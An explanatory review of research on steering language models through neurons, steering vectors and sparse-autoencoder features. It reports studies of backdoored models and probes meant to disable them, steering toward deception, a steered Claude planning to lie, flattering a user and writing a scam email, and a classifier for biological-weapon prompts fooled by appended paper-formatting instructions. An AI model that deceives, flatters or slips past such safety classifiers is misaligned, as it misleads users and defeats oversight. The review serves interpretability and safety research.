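Bas and Novak steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impressions of famous scientists. For each behaviour, they wrote prompts that called for it and prompts that called for the opposite or for neutral behaviour. They steered with the difference between the average activations on the two sets, not with single neurons or features. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance.

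Steering did a lot of damage. Average coherence was 49.3, against about 88 for prompting. Relevance fell to 44.0, while two prompted models had 78.6 and 82.4. The marks for the behaviours themselves varied much more by type:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
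| Stock characters, such as pirates and vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't add knowledge. A direction for Marie Curie might shift the style of an answer, but it does not add facts about her life. This fits the earlier point about the limits of a constant push.

However, the division is less neat than they suggest. Talking like a pirate takes hardly any knowledge beyond a few words, yet steering did much worse than prompting there too. They also tried only one layer, and acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviours better.

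Averaging the trait and coherence scores separately also hides whether the same answers scored well on both, which AxBench's method would have revealed. Suppose half the answers show the trait perfectly but are gibberish, and the other half are perfectly clear but lack the trait. Both averages would be 50, though no answer is usable, while the harmonic mean for each answer would be 0. Averages of 71.3 for misalignment and 49.3 for coherence over all behaviours therefore don't show how many answers were both deceptive and readable.

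Damage to the model may even have raised some scores. Steering raised scores for hallucination (inventing facts) more than 60 points above those from prompting. A disrupted model may well write false statements without having acquired a tendency to make things up. Steering it equally hard in a random direction would show how much of the increase came from disruption alone.

### Random directions and other controls

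A steering method can look weak when compared with steering in a random direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. Anthropic had earlier reported, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, that a direction in a model's activations could reveal whether a prompt would set off such behaviour. A direction used for detection is called a probe.

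Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and steered the models along it. This was no better at stopping backdoors than steering along random directions. Without that comparison, every backdoor that stopped working would have counted as a success for the probe. A direction built from the trigger, which someone who suspects a backdoor won't normally know, did better. This suggests that the comparison can distinguish a useful direction from a useless one.

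The result is another example of the gap between selectivity and control. Anthropic's researchers could read the information very easily from the activations, and guessed that this might partly be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoors. Being able to read the information doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction to decide what to do.

A fair random control must move the residual stream as far as the real intervention does. Adding the same amount to two neurons' activations can move it by different distances. If one neuron's output vector has length 0.5 and the other's has length 2, adding 10 to both activations moves the residual stream by 5 in one case and 20 in the other. The control also needs the same number of attempts, so a researcher who tries 50 neurons and reports the best should compare it with the best of 50 random ones.

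A random direction shows the effect of adding any vector of the same size as the steering vector. A randomly chosen neuron is probably a tougher comparison, because training gave it an output vector that later layers may respond to.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. Researchers often use these tests to show that an intervention left the rest of the model intact. Suppose that steering ruins each token with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. A one-letter answer would then be undamaged 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer would be undamaged only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

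To test whether an intervention is specific, a researcher can also ask the judge about concepts other than the target. If turning up a neuron for poisons makes illness, crime and grief appear just as often as poisons, it is better described as a neuron for gloomy subjects. Asking the same questions about unsteered text shows how often the judge reports concepts that aren't there.

A subtler mistake is to choose a steering strength and score it on the same prompts, which can inflate its success rate. Suppose a researcher tests five strengths on five prompts and keeps the best, when each strength really works on half of all prompts. Each has a 6/32 chance of working on at least four of the five. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one strength does so is 1 − (26/32)⁵, or about 65%. The researcher would then probably report a success rate of 80% or more, but on new prompts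 the chosen strength would work half the time on average. Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the strength on half the instructions for a concept and scoring it on the held-out half. Jørgensen and Hansen do much the same with repeated splits.

Fixing the strength before the final test also matters because one direction can do different things at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths, including writing in a negative tone. He also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour, but whose sum produced a third, unrelated one. He trained the vectors specifically to do this, so they don't show that ordinary neurons or features behave the same way. But a researcher who was free to pick the strength after the test could have presented the first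 vector as the direction for any of its four behaviours.

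## How the strength of an intervention changes its effect

The number that a researcher adds to a neuron's activation means little by itself, because output vectors differ in length and the length of the residual stream varies between layers. In June 2026, Liu proposed a common scale for these interventions and used it to study when a single neuron can change a model's behavior before its text becomes incoherent. Strength can also change what an intervention does, since Hewitt trained a vector to do different things at different strengths. Both results limit what researchers can infer from successful steering about where a model stores a concept.

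### A common scale for steering

The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before a layer reads it. After rescaling, (3, 4) and (30, 40) become the same vector, so only the direction matters. Liu therefore measures an intervention's strength by how far it turns the stream toward the neuron's output vector.

Let r be the stream, v the output vector and t the amount added to the neuron's activation. The new stream is r + tv. Writing ‖r‖ for the length of r, Liu defines a "coherence budget" and a relative strength:

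B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖  and  g = t / B

When t equals B, the push is exactly as long as the stream, and g is 1.

The stream and the output vector usually start out almost at right angles, as unrelated directions do in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The stream and the push are then the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side. The cosine of the angle between the new stream and v, which Liu calls the alignment, is

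alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

Suppose the stream has length 50 and the output vector has length 0.5, so that B is 100:

| Added to the activation | g | Alignment | Angle the stream turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 17° |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 146 | 1.46 | 0.82 | 56° |
| 500 | 5 | 0.98 | 79° |

Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This close match is partly expected because the formula is mostly geometry, but it confirms that the right-angle assumption is sound for most neurons. A few neurons that are already strongly active need a corrected version of the formula.

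At the bottom of the table, the residual stream points almost directly along v regardless of the prompt. Later layers then have little information left to tell prompts apart, and the model repeats itself or produces scrambled words. Liu detects this collapse mainly by measuring the share of distinct word pairs.

A neuron can control a behaviour coherently only if the behaviour flips at a lower alignment than the one at which the text collapses. Liu calls the range between these two points the control window. If the text collapses first, no intervention strength will give coherent control.

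### A neuron that turns addition into multiplication

The clearest example comes from harmless arithmetic in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Given "3+4=", the model normally answers 7. When one neuron's activation is pushed far enough, the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" instead. A program can check whether the answer is the sum or the product, so this experiment avoids the problems of LLM judges.

The sums stay correct up to an alignment of about 0.3, or g ≈ 0.31. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the model switches to multiplication. The output starts to deteriorate near 0.75, and at 0.90 the model no longer produces any products. Randomly chosen neurons in the same model made the text collapse at g = 1.46 on average, an alignment of about 0.82. Liu gives a similar value, 0.84, for the multiplication neuron. The strongest usable intervention is therefore almost five times as strong as the weakest.

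Liu also ran the control missing from the suicide experiment, pushing ten random neurons from the same layer, with similar budgets, by the same relative amounts. None of them produced multiplication, and the model kept adding correctly. Other neurons could still have the effect, since the layer has 14,336, but pushing just any neuron hard clearly doesn't cause it. Pushing the multiplication neuron also produced multiplication when the prompt included worked examples of addition.

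The neuron cannot be doing the multiplication, because the push is constant while the product changes with every prompt. Liu concludes that the neuron selects a behaviour the model can already carry out. This fits the earlier point that a model can comply fluently with a harmful request without producing usable content.

A second neuron, in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, makes the model answer English questions in Chinese. This happened on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt demanded an answer in English. The switch to Chinese also occurs at an alignment of around 0.3. A third neuron, in a small Qwen3.5 model, makes the model respond to every simple sum by saying the problem is "mathematically impossible". This effect requires an alignment of about 0.6, or g = 0.75, so a researcher who tested all three neurons at g = 0.4 would probably have missed it.

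Some behaviours may have no such neuron. Llama could write JSON, a structured data format, perfectly well when asked, but Liu found no single neuron that would make it answer in JSON instead of prose. Liu tested 1,200 neurons without success, and also ran a quicker screen of 57,344 neurons, ranking them by how much they raised the probability of an opening brace, the character that starts a JSON object. Some of the top-ranked neurons produced the brace, but the best one produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four.

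The search for a neuron that reverses sorting order also failed. The model had to sort numbers from smallest to largest, and intervening on the best candidate neuron seemed to reverse the order on two of 12 lists. Both lists began with their largest number. Intervening on many unrelated neurons had the same effect on those lists, while on other lists the interventions mostly scrambled the numbers. The damaged model had produced the target answer by accident, so counting successes alone would have wrongly suggested that the neuron reverses sorting order.

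### The flip can take time to appear

The strength needed to flip a behaviour also depends on how much text the model writes. Well inside the control window, the language neuron changes the first token, but near the lower edge the switch takes longer. Half the prompts showed some Chinese within one token at an alignment of about 0.28, but this took 96 tokens at 0.20. Stopping the experiment after 50 tokens would have made the neuron appear to have no effect at 0.20.

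For the multiplication neuron, by contrast, increasing the strength did not make products appear sooner. No prompt showed a product within the first six tokens at any of 13 strengths, and the first products appeared at eight tokens. Liu acknowledges that part of the delay occurs because the model writes out "3 × 4 =" before the answer.

Liu then stopped the intervention partway through generation. The model mostly went back to addition, giving products on only 8% to 33% of prompts, but it continued in Chinese on 83% to 100%. When Liu gave the unmodified model a Chinese opening, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. This suggests that the Chinese persists mostly because of the text the model has already written, which supports the earlier guess about how the steered stories about suicide stay consistent.

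### Why Gemma-3 collapses sooner

Google's Gemma-3 breaks down under much weaker interventions. In the 4-billion-parameter version, changing random neurons made the text collapse at g = 0.31 on average, an alignment of about 0.30. Llama's multiplication neuron has only just begun to work at that point. A Gemma-3 neuron with the same flip point would have essentially no control window, but one that flips at a lower alignment could still have one.

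Liu attributes this fragility to the shape of the residual stream. In Gemma-3, a single dimension accounts for almost all of the stream's length. In a stream of (100, 3, 4), for example, the first entry might be much the same on every prompt, so that the useful information is in the other two. The whole vector has a length of about 100, but the useful part has a length of only 5. A push at g = 0.31 has a length of about 31. If it falls on the last two entries, it is about six times as long as the useful part.

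The explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on one model, Gemma-3. Across eight models, collapse tended to come later when the length was spread over more dimensions, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The seven models other than Gemma-3 all collapsed between 1.37 and 1.79, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5, whose stream is also fairly concentrated.

Gemma-3 has a second protection because it rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream. Raising one neuron's activation gives it a larger share of the layer's output, but the total stays roughly the same size. If the stream has length 100 and the layer's output always has length 20, a neuron that supplies all of that output reaches only g = 0.2. In the four Gemma-3 neurons that Liu tested this way, the alignment never rose above 0.19, and the text remained coherent.

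Two interventions that are equivalent in Llama and Qwen therefore have different effects in Gemma-3. Turning up the neuron itself can raise the alignment only up to the limit. Adding the neuron's output vector directly to the residual stream bypasses the limit and can raise the alignment as high as the researcher likes, although the text collapses long before the alignment reaches its highest values. Steering with SAE features usually adds to the stream directly, so a feature may work in a model where no single neuron could.

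### Can anyone predict the window?

The condition for control is almost true by definition. Coherent control means that the behaviour has changed and the text has not collapsed, so the behaviour must change at a lower intervention strength than the one at which the text collapses. Liu admits that the condition as written is "close to a definition", and says that its empirical content lies in predicting both thresholds before anyone intervenes.

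To test this, Liu wrote down predictions for 15 new neurons in five models before measuring them. The predicted collapse points were off by an average of 0.14 on the alignment scale, or about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of each network. Liu also predicted whether each neuron would have a control window at all, and was right for 11 of the 15. Always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10.

One extra correct answer in 15 is no evidence of predictive skill, so Liu treats the error on the collapse point as the main result. But an error of 0.14 can be large in practice, because the curve flattens at high strengths. If the predicted alignment is 0.82, an error of that size in either direction gives a range of 0.68 to 0.96, which corresponds to values of g from about 0.9 to 3.4.

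Liu predicted a collapse point for 14 of the neurons, adjusting it for the model and the layer. Based on the published figures, guessing 0.82 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for both Gemma-3 neurons would have given the same average error, so the adjustments for individual layers added nothing overall. The useful part of the theory is the simpler idea that collapse depends on the size of the push relative to the stream. The evidence for this is decent, since in five Qwen and Llama models the average collapse point of random neurons stayed between g = 1.37 and 1.65, even though the length of the stream varied roughly tenfold between layers.

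The flip point is much harder to predict. Liu used the same value for nearly all the neurons in the test, based on the type of behaviour, but the measured flip points varied widely around it. An attempt to predict flips from the model's response to weak pushes also failed, because neurons that controlled a behaviour responded much like random ones until the push was strong enough.

The theory is also hard to refute. Liu had predicted that two neurons near the end of their networks would control behaviour, but neither had any effect at strengths that left the text readable, probably because too few layers remained to act on the change. Under a rule set in advance, these count as wrong predictions but not as violations of the law, because a behaviour that never flips has no flip point to compare with the collapse point.

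### Why gradients missed the neurons that mattered

Researchers often use gradients to search for important neurons. A gradient measures how quickly a score, such as the preference for "12" over "7", would change if a neuron's activation rose by a tiny amount. One backward pass computes this for every neuron, which takes much less compute than testing them one by one. But in a pool of 61 neurons, the multiplication neuron ranked last by gradient, and the language neuron was in the bottom few percent of its ranking.

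The simpler of Liu's two reasons is that neurons with long output vectors tend to have larger gradients, because they move the stream further for each unit of activation. But these neurons also have a smaller budget B and make the text collapse sooner.

The other reason is that a tiny push can be a poor guide to a large one. Take two imaginary neurons, and let c be the alignment. The behaviour flips when the score rises above zero:

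- Neuron P: score = −1 + c
- Neuron Q: score = −1 + 11c²

At c = 0, the slope is 1 for P and 0 for Q, so a gradient-based ranking puts P first and assigns Q no effect. But P's score reaches zero only at c = 1, well beyond the point where the text has collapsed, while Q's reaches zero at c = √(1/11), or about 0.30.

According to Liu, real controlling neurons tend to resemble Q because their output vectors are nearly at right angles to the direction that immediately affects the score. Later layers have to amplify the change before it affects the score. This description fits the language neuron better than the multiplication neuron, which Liu describes elsewhere as pushing partly along the relevant direction.

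Curvature (the 11 in Q's formula) was not a good search tool either. The multiplication neuron ranked first by curvature in the pool of 61, but in a search of 200 neurons in two Qwen models, those with the highest curvature had no real effect on arithmetic. A better method was to compare activations on contrasting prompts, take the neurons that differed most, and test them by steering over a range of strengths. Liu limits the criticism to simple gradients for the next token. Gradient methods that average over many strengths, or follow the text as the model writes it, might do better.

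For harmful concepts, a low gradient is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is harmless. A gradient-based search that finds few or no harmful neurons is also less reassuring, at least where someone could change neuron activations by a large amount.

### One vector for four behaviours

Liu's control window rests on the assumption that a direction has one main effect, which appears at some strength and ends in collapse. Hewitt shows that this is not always true. He challenges the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions in its activations. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) describes this hypothesis as one of two theories behind the use of sparse autoencoders.

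Hewitt takes two more precise claims from a July 2024 update by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the same concept, or more confidence that it is present. If a text is only probably about Monday, the model should add a shorter Monday vector. "Composition as addition" means that the model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors. For example, the sum of the vectors for informal writing and feedback represents informal feedback.

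Hewitt's vector with four behaviours is a counterexample to the first claim. He trained the vector so that, at each strength, the model gave high probability to example answers for a different behaviour. A penalty discouraged unnecessary changes to the model's other predictions. One behaviour was a negative tone, which he chose because the model's answers already tended to be positive. Each strength produced its own behaviour without the other three.

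His pair of vectors is a counterexample to the second claim, which implies that adding them should give both behaviours at once. Their sum is unrelated to either behaviour.

These results seem strange if a vector is a label for a concept, but they are less strange for a network full of thresholds. Suppose three neurons read the strength x of a push, and start to fire when it passes 1, 2 and 3:

behaviour 1 = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

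This is 1 at x = 2, and 0 at x = 1, 3, 4 and above. Three more neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 could produce a second behaviour that peaks at x = 4. The same direction then produces the first behaviour at strength 2, neither at strength 3, and the second at strength 4.

The sum of two vectors can work in a similar way. If a and b are the strengths of two pushes, let the three behaviours be

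max(0, a − b),  max(0, b − a)  and  max(0, a + b − 1)

Only the first is on when a = 1 and b = 0, and only the second is on when a = 0 and b = 1. When both are 1, the first two cancel and only the third remains. Real models have far more neurons to combine, and this example shows only that no unusual mechanism is needed.

### From "steering works" to "the concept is stored here"

If adding a vector makes a model write about a concept, this does not show that the model stores the concept in that direction, though people often infer that it does. Adding Hewitt's first vector produces four different behaviours, so by the same inference the model would store all four in one direction.

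An experiment at a single strength shows only that this push, in this layer, produced this behaviour on these prompts. That is enough to show that the push was sufficient for the behaviour, and it may be all that someone needs to know to assess a risk. Separate tests are needed to establish whether a smaller push would produce a milder version of the behaviour, whether subtracting the vector would remove the concept, and whether the direction is active when the model processes the concept without intervention.

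Hewitt trained his vectors specifically to behave this way, so they may depend on a quirk that the model never uses on ordinary text.

Hewitt disagrees. He sees no reason to regard SAE features, or differences between average activations, as more natural than trained vectors. He argues that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd objects, and that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He asks anyone who considers the distinction crucial to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

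His point about performance is not very convincing, for the same reason that ReFT-r1's success did not show that the model normally uses ReFT-r1's directions. But his challenge is fair, since steering papers rarely explain what would make a direction natural. A direction could reasonably count as natural if the model's own activations move along it, about as far as the intervention pushes them, when the concept comes up in ordinary text. A neuron's output vector automatically meets the first part of this criterion, because the model itself adds that vector to the residual stream. Whether it meets the second part depends on the strength of the intervention. A push well beyond the neuron's usual range, like the one in a printed example from the suicide experiment, may produce activations that the model never reaches by itself. At that strength, there is no more reason to call the neuron's vector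 natural than a trained one.

Some directions may be truly linear, or close enough over the range that matters, and Hewitt doesn't claim that every direction behaves like his. He objects to treating linearity as a safe assumption, and recommends putting the effort into strong evaluations of what an intervention does.

### Vectors that nobody trained to misbehave

Steering vectors made by more ordinary methods can also be unreliable. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs for every behaviour tested, and on some inputs was the opposite of the intended one. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports the same for vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but a vector can do so and still fail on many prompts. For example, a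 vector that raises a score by 2 on seven out of ten prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other three has an average effect of +0.8.

The vector may not represent the intended concept. The 2024 paper found that models were easier to steer toward some answer positions or tokens than others. If a researcher builds an "honesty" vector from multiple-choice questions where the honest answer is usually A, the vector might raise the honesty score just by making the model choose A more often. The researcher could detect this by swapping the order of the answers, but not by changing the strength of the intervention.

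Different vectors can also have much the same effect. The seven types of prompt often gave vectors that pointed in different directions, and none was clearly better than the rest. jacob g w, a participant in the 2024 MATS research programme, also reported several steering vectors that set off very similar behaviours. If many directions produce a behaviour, successful steering with one of them cannot show that the behaviour is stored there, and blocking one may leave others available.

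*Understanding (Un)Reliability* found that ordinary steering vectors worked better when the prompt pairs used to compute them gave similar differences in activation. If two pairs give differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), which is close to both. If they give (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is still (1, 0), but it describes neither pair well. Researchers can check this agreement before choosing a strength, because the check requires no steering.

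In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla tested more directly whether a vector that steers a model toward a concept also represents that concept. If a steering vector for baseball represents baseball, a sparse autoencoder that breaks the vector down into features should rank the baseball feature among the main ones. Shukla tested 950 concepts in a small Gemma-2 model, using four steering methods at five layers. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

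This failure shows that a steering vector and a feature can have the same name but almost nothing else in common. The cause is unclear. The steering vectors may work without representing their concepts, or the problem may lie in the features, since the AxBench results showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to what the feature does when it is amplified.

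## Turning up learned features in Claude

The SAE features in AxBench came from small open models. In May 2024, before AxBench, Anthropic steered a commercial chatbot, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found features in it for deception, hatred, biological weapons and other worrying subjects, turned some up, and published examples of what Claude then wrote. The model is long out of date, but later studies, most of them by Anthropic, have tested what those examples seemed to show.

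### Finding features for dangerous subjects

Templeton and colleagues trained their three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. Dead features, which never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, made up about 2% of the autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% of the one with 4 million and 65% of the one with 34 million, so the largest had only about 12 million working features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the rest remained in an error term that no feature describes.

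Nobody can read through 12 million features, so the researchers usually searched by giving Claude a short text on a subject and looking at which features fired most strongly. Many of those features track grammar or punctuation, so the researchers often kept only the features that fired on every text in a set about the subject and on none in a contrasting set.

They also looked for features by their effect on Claude's output. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot" when Claude refused to tell a user how to make an illegal drug. The largest contribution came from a general feature for harm, which fires on text about drugs, card theft, slurs and violence. A feature that detects harmful content can therefore help cause a refusal, and a developer who turned it off to make the model safer might make it less safe.

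The features' labels may be imprecise. The paper's main text calls one feature "Developing biological weapons", but the appendix calls it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". The second label seems more accurate, because the printed examples include general remarks about why such weapons are dangerous. It suggests that the feature represents a topic rather than knowledge of how to develop the weapons.

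Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

### What happened when they turned the features up

To test a feature, the researchers fixed its activation at a multiple of the highest value it had reached on ordinary text. They did this at every token and left the error term unchanged. The published examples use multiples from 2 to 20.

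| Feature | What Claude did |
| --- | --- |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Claimed to be the bridge |
| Insecure code | Wrote a program with a memory bug that attackers could exploit |
| Flattery | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented a common saying |
| Secrecy | Planned, in its written notes, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | Wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do |
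| Hatred and slurs | Alternated between racist text and attacks on itself for writing it |
| Internal conflict | Admitted that it could not really forget a word, after normally claiming that it had |

These examples are fairly good evidence that one feature can be enough to change what Claude writes. They include topics, such as the bridge, and behaviour closer to a disposition, such as flattery and secrecy. But they are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how often the same intervention would work on other prompts.

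Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond any value they had observed on ordinary text, which also counts against the idea that a single feature carries the whole concept. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, and they were changing only one. If so, ordinary text about a concept activates a group of features, and one of them can replace the group only when it is several times stronger than usual. Pushing a feature to around 100 times its observed maximum typically made Claude produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

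With the hatred feature turned up, Claude produced racist text but also condemned it, so some of its training against hate speech was probably still having an effect. Templeton and colleagues stress that the result doesn't mean Claude would write racist text in normal use.

Templeton and colleagues also compared seven features with steering vectors made from the one or two example texts used to find each feature. Two of the vectors steered as well as the features, and the other five failed. The test was small and used hand-tuned strengths, and they expected that vectors made from more examples might do as well as features or better. AxBench later gave this some support, since the difference of means scored higher than SAE features in its original test.

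Templeton and colleagues make modest claims about safety, and say explicitly that they had not shown any feature to be useful for it. They were not surprised that Claude had features for betrayal, flattery and killer robots, because its training text contained many stories about them. They consider it more important to learn when such features fire than to know that they exist. Even then, it may be unclear what the firing means. Some features for dangerous AI fired when users asked Claude about itself, but the model might use such a feature to explain that it is harmless.

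### Why there may be no single "feature for X"

Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. The features in the larger dictionaries point in similar directions to the one in the smallest but represent more specific concepts.

A toy example shows why training produces narrower features in larger dictionaries. Suppose the model represents the Golden Gate Bridge as (1, 0.2) and San Francisco's fog as (1, −0.2). A dictionary with room for only one San Francisco feature might use (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.04 on each. A larger dictionary can have one feature for the bridge and another for the fog, which reduces both errors to zero. Only one feature is active at a time in both dictionaries, so the penalty that keeps features sparse hardly changes. The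 model's activations are the same with either dictionary.

Because of splitting, a researcher could find several features that are each sufficient to produce a general topic but not necessary for it. The two directions in the example have a cosine of about 0.92, so strong pushes along them move the stream in nearly the same way, and either might make the model write about San Francisco. But turning off the bridge feature would not affect a text about fog.

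Harmful subjects are also split across several features. The appendix lists at least seven features in the largest dictionary that concern biological weapons, engineered viruses or the release of dangerous pathogens, and another for smallpox. Two of them have almost identical labels about making viruses more dangerous. The phrase "the feature for biological weapons" is therefore misleading unless the writer names the dictionary, and even then several features may fit. A monitor that tracked only one of them could miss text that activates the others.

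A dictionary can also lack a feature for something the model knows. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own feature depended heavily on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance was about even for a concept that occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of working features (for example, slightly less than once per 12 million tokens with 12 million working features). Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features.

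This makes it harder to find dangerous knowledge by looking through a list of features. Specialised hazardous facts may be rare enough to have no feature of their own, but the model can still represent them by combining broader features. For example, it could represent New York City with one feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State.

### The test on social bias

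In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported a more systematic test on the same model. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, and steered with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that reveal stereotypes in nine categories, including age, gender and disability, and with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. They also gave the steered model one knowledge test on academic subjects and another on biomedical research.

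Knowledge scores held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range. Anthropic was surprised that all 29 features had the same range. The spacing of the tested strengths might explain some of this. If the nine strengths were evenly spaced from −20 to 20, they were five units apart, so features with different limits between 5 and 10 would have appeared to have the same limit.

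Some of the famous examples fall outside this range if the October report uses the same units as the May study, which it cites for its method. Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge with the feature set to ten times its maximum. The example is still valid, but it is poor evidence that someone could change one trait and keep a useful chatbot.

Within the range −5 to 5, many features had the expected effect. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47%. But side effects could be just as large. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature raised them by only 3.9%.

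Le and Li's ratio for language neurons roughly measures how specific these interventions were. It is at most 10/(10 + 13), or 0.43, for the gender feature and at most 50/(50 + 21.6), or 0.70, for the anti-abortion feature.

Some of this overlap may come from the subjects rather than the features. In much of the text Claude learned from, people who oppose abortion are also more likely to oppose immigration. In a limited trial, Anthropic found that prompting had side effects comparable to steering. It is harder to explain why a gender feature would affect age bias. All 29 features concerned bias or politics, so the study cannot show whether steering an unrelated feature equally strongly would have had the same effect.

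The gender feature also shows the difference between a topic and a disposition. It fires on text that discusses bias, often critically, but turning it up increased measured bias. Anthropic suggests Claude may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the test counts as bias. In the May study, turning up the same feature had made Claude more likely to refer to a nurse as "she" and to add that most nurses have historically been women.

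Two features for impartiality did better, lowering bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while accuracy on the BBQ questions held steady. This is probably the most encouraging result in the study. A third feature, for political neutrality, raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which counts as neutral when there are two sides to choose from. But a model guessing at random would also choose each side half the time, so this figure alone can't show whether the feature made the model more balanced or just impaired it.

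Other research has found similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that feature steering in Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model lowered scores on factual recall and reasoning and made the model refuse more harmless requests. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models, but after fine-tuning it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which did not show in the overall scores.

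### Detecting biological weapons with many features

Detection is easier than steering, because a classifier can use many features at once and doesn't have to change what the model writes. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of a model's feature activations, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability that the prompt is harmful. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the raw activations. They used Claude 3 Sonnet and a smaller model, with dictionaries trained on extra biology text.

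On synthetic prompts, the features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, provided the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On a set of human prompts, the raw activations did slightly better in Claude. The features had a clearer advantage on synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with a ROC AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the raw activations. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

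The researchers also tried decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about individual features. A simplified tree used three features, one for dangerous pathogens and two for technical aspects of spreading or preserving them. Such trees are easy to follow, but even trees with up to five questions in a row, which can use at most 31 features, did worse than the weighted sums. Reducing each activation to a yes or no may explain part of the loss, but the result suggests that detecting this subject well takes more than a handful of features.

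One feature that mattered to the weighted sums had nothing to do with biology. It fires on instructions for formatting academic papers, which were more common in the harmless training prompts, so the classifier learned to treat them as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers added each of three versions of such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier judged almost all 900 results to be harmless. The classifier based on raw activations made the same mistake. But the features had labels, which helped the researchers find the flaw. Attacks designed from the raw activations were much less effective.

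A classifier trained only on the error term, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, did about as well as the others. This was the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that features contain the concept. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature activations. If a feature's true activation is 10 and the autoencoder measures 8, then 2 remains in the error term. Setting the feature to zero would remove only the 8, so a test for necessity could fail because the removal was incomplete. The researchers did not test this explanation.

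Overall, they call raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters more than being able to interpret the classifier.

### Predicting which features will steer

If several features seem to represent the same concept, it would help to know in advance which of them affects the output. Arad and colleagues tried to predict this by briefly turning each feature up. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner described another method, looking at the later features that each feature influences.

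Their first example is a pair of features for "green". Both fire on the word, both directly promote tokens related to green, and both are active when Claude reads a question about the colour of grass. Turning down the second changes the answer from green to red, but turning down the first does nothing. The first connects mainly to features for the codes that web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, turning down this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A test with only the grass question would have suggested that the first feature had no effect.

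To find these connections, the researchers calculate how strongly each feature's output affects each later feature, then weight the result by how the two activate together on ordinary text. Without the weighting, the list could include strong connections that have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together.

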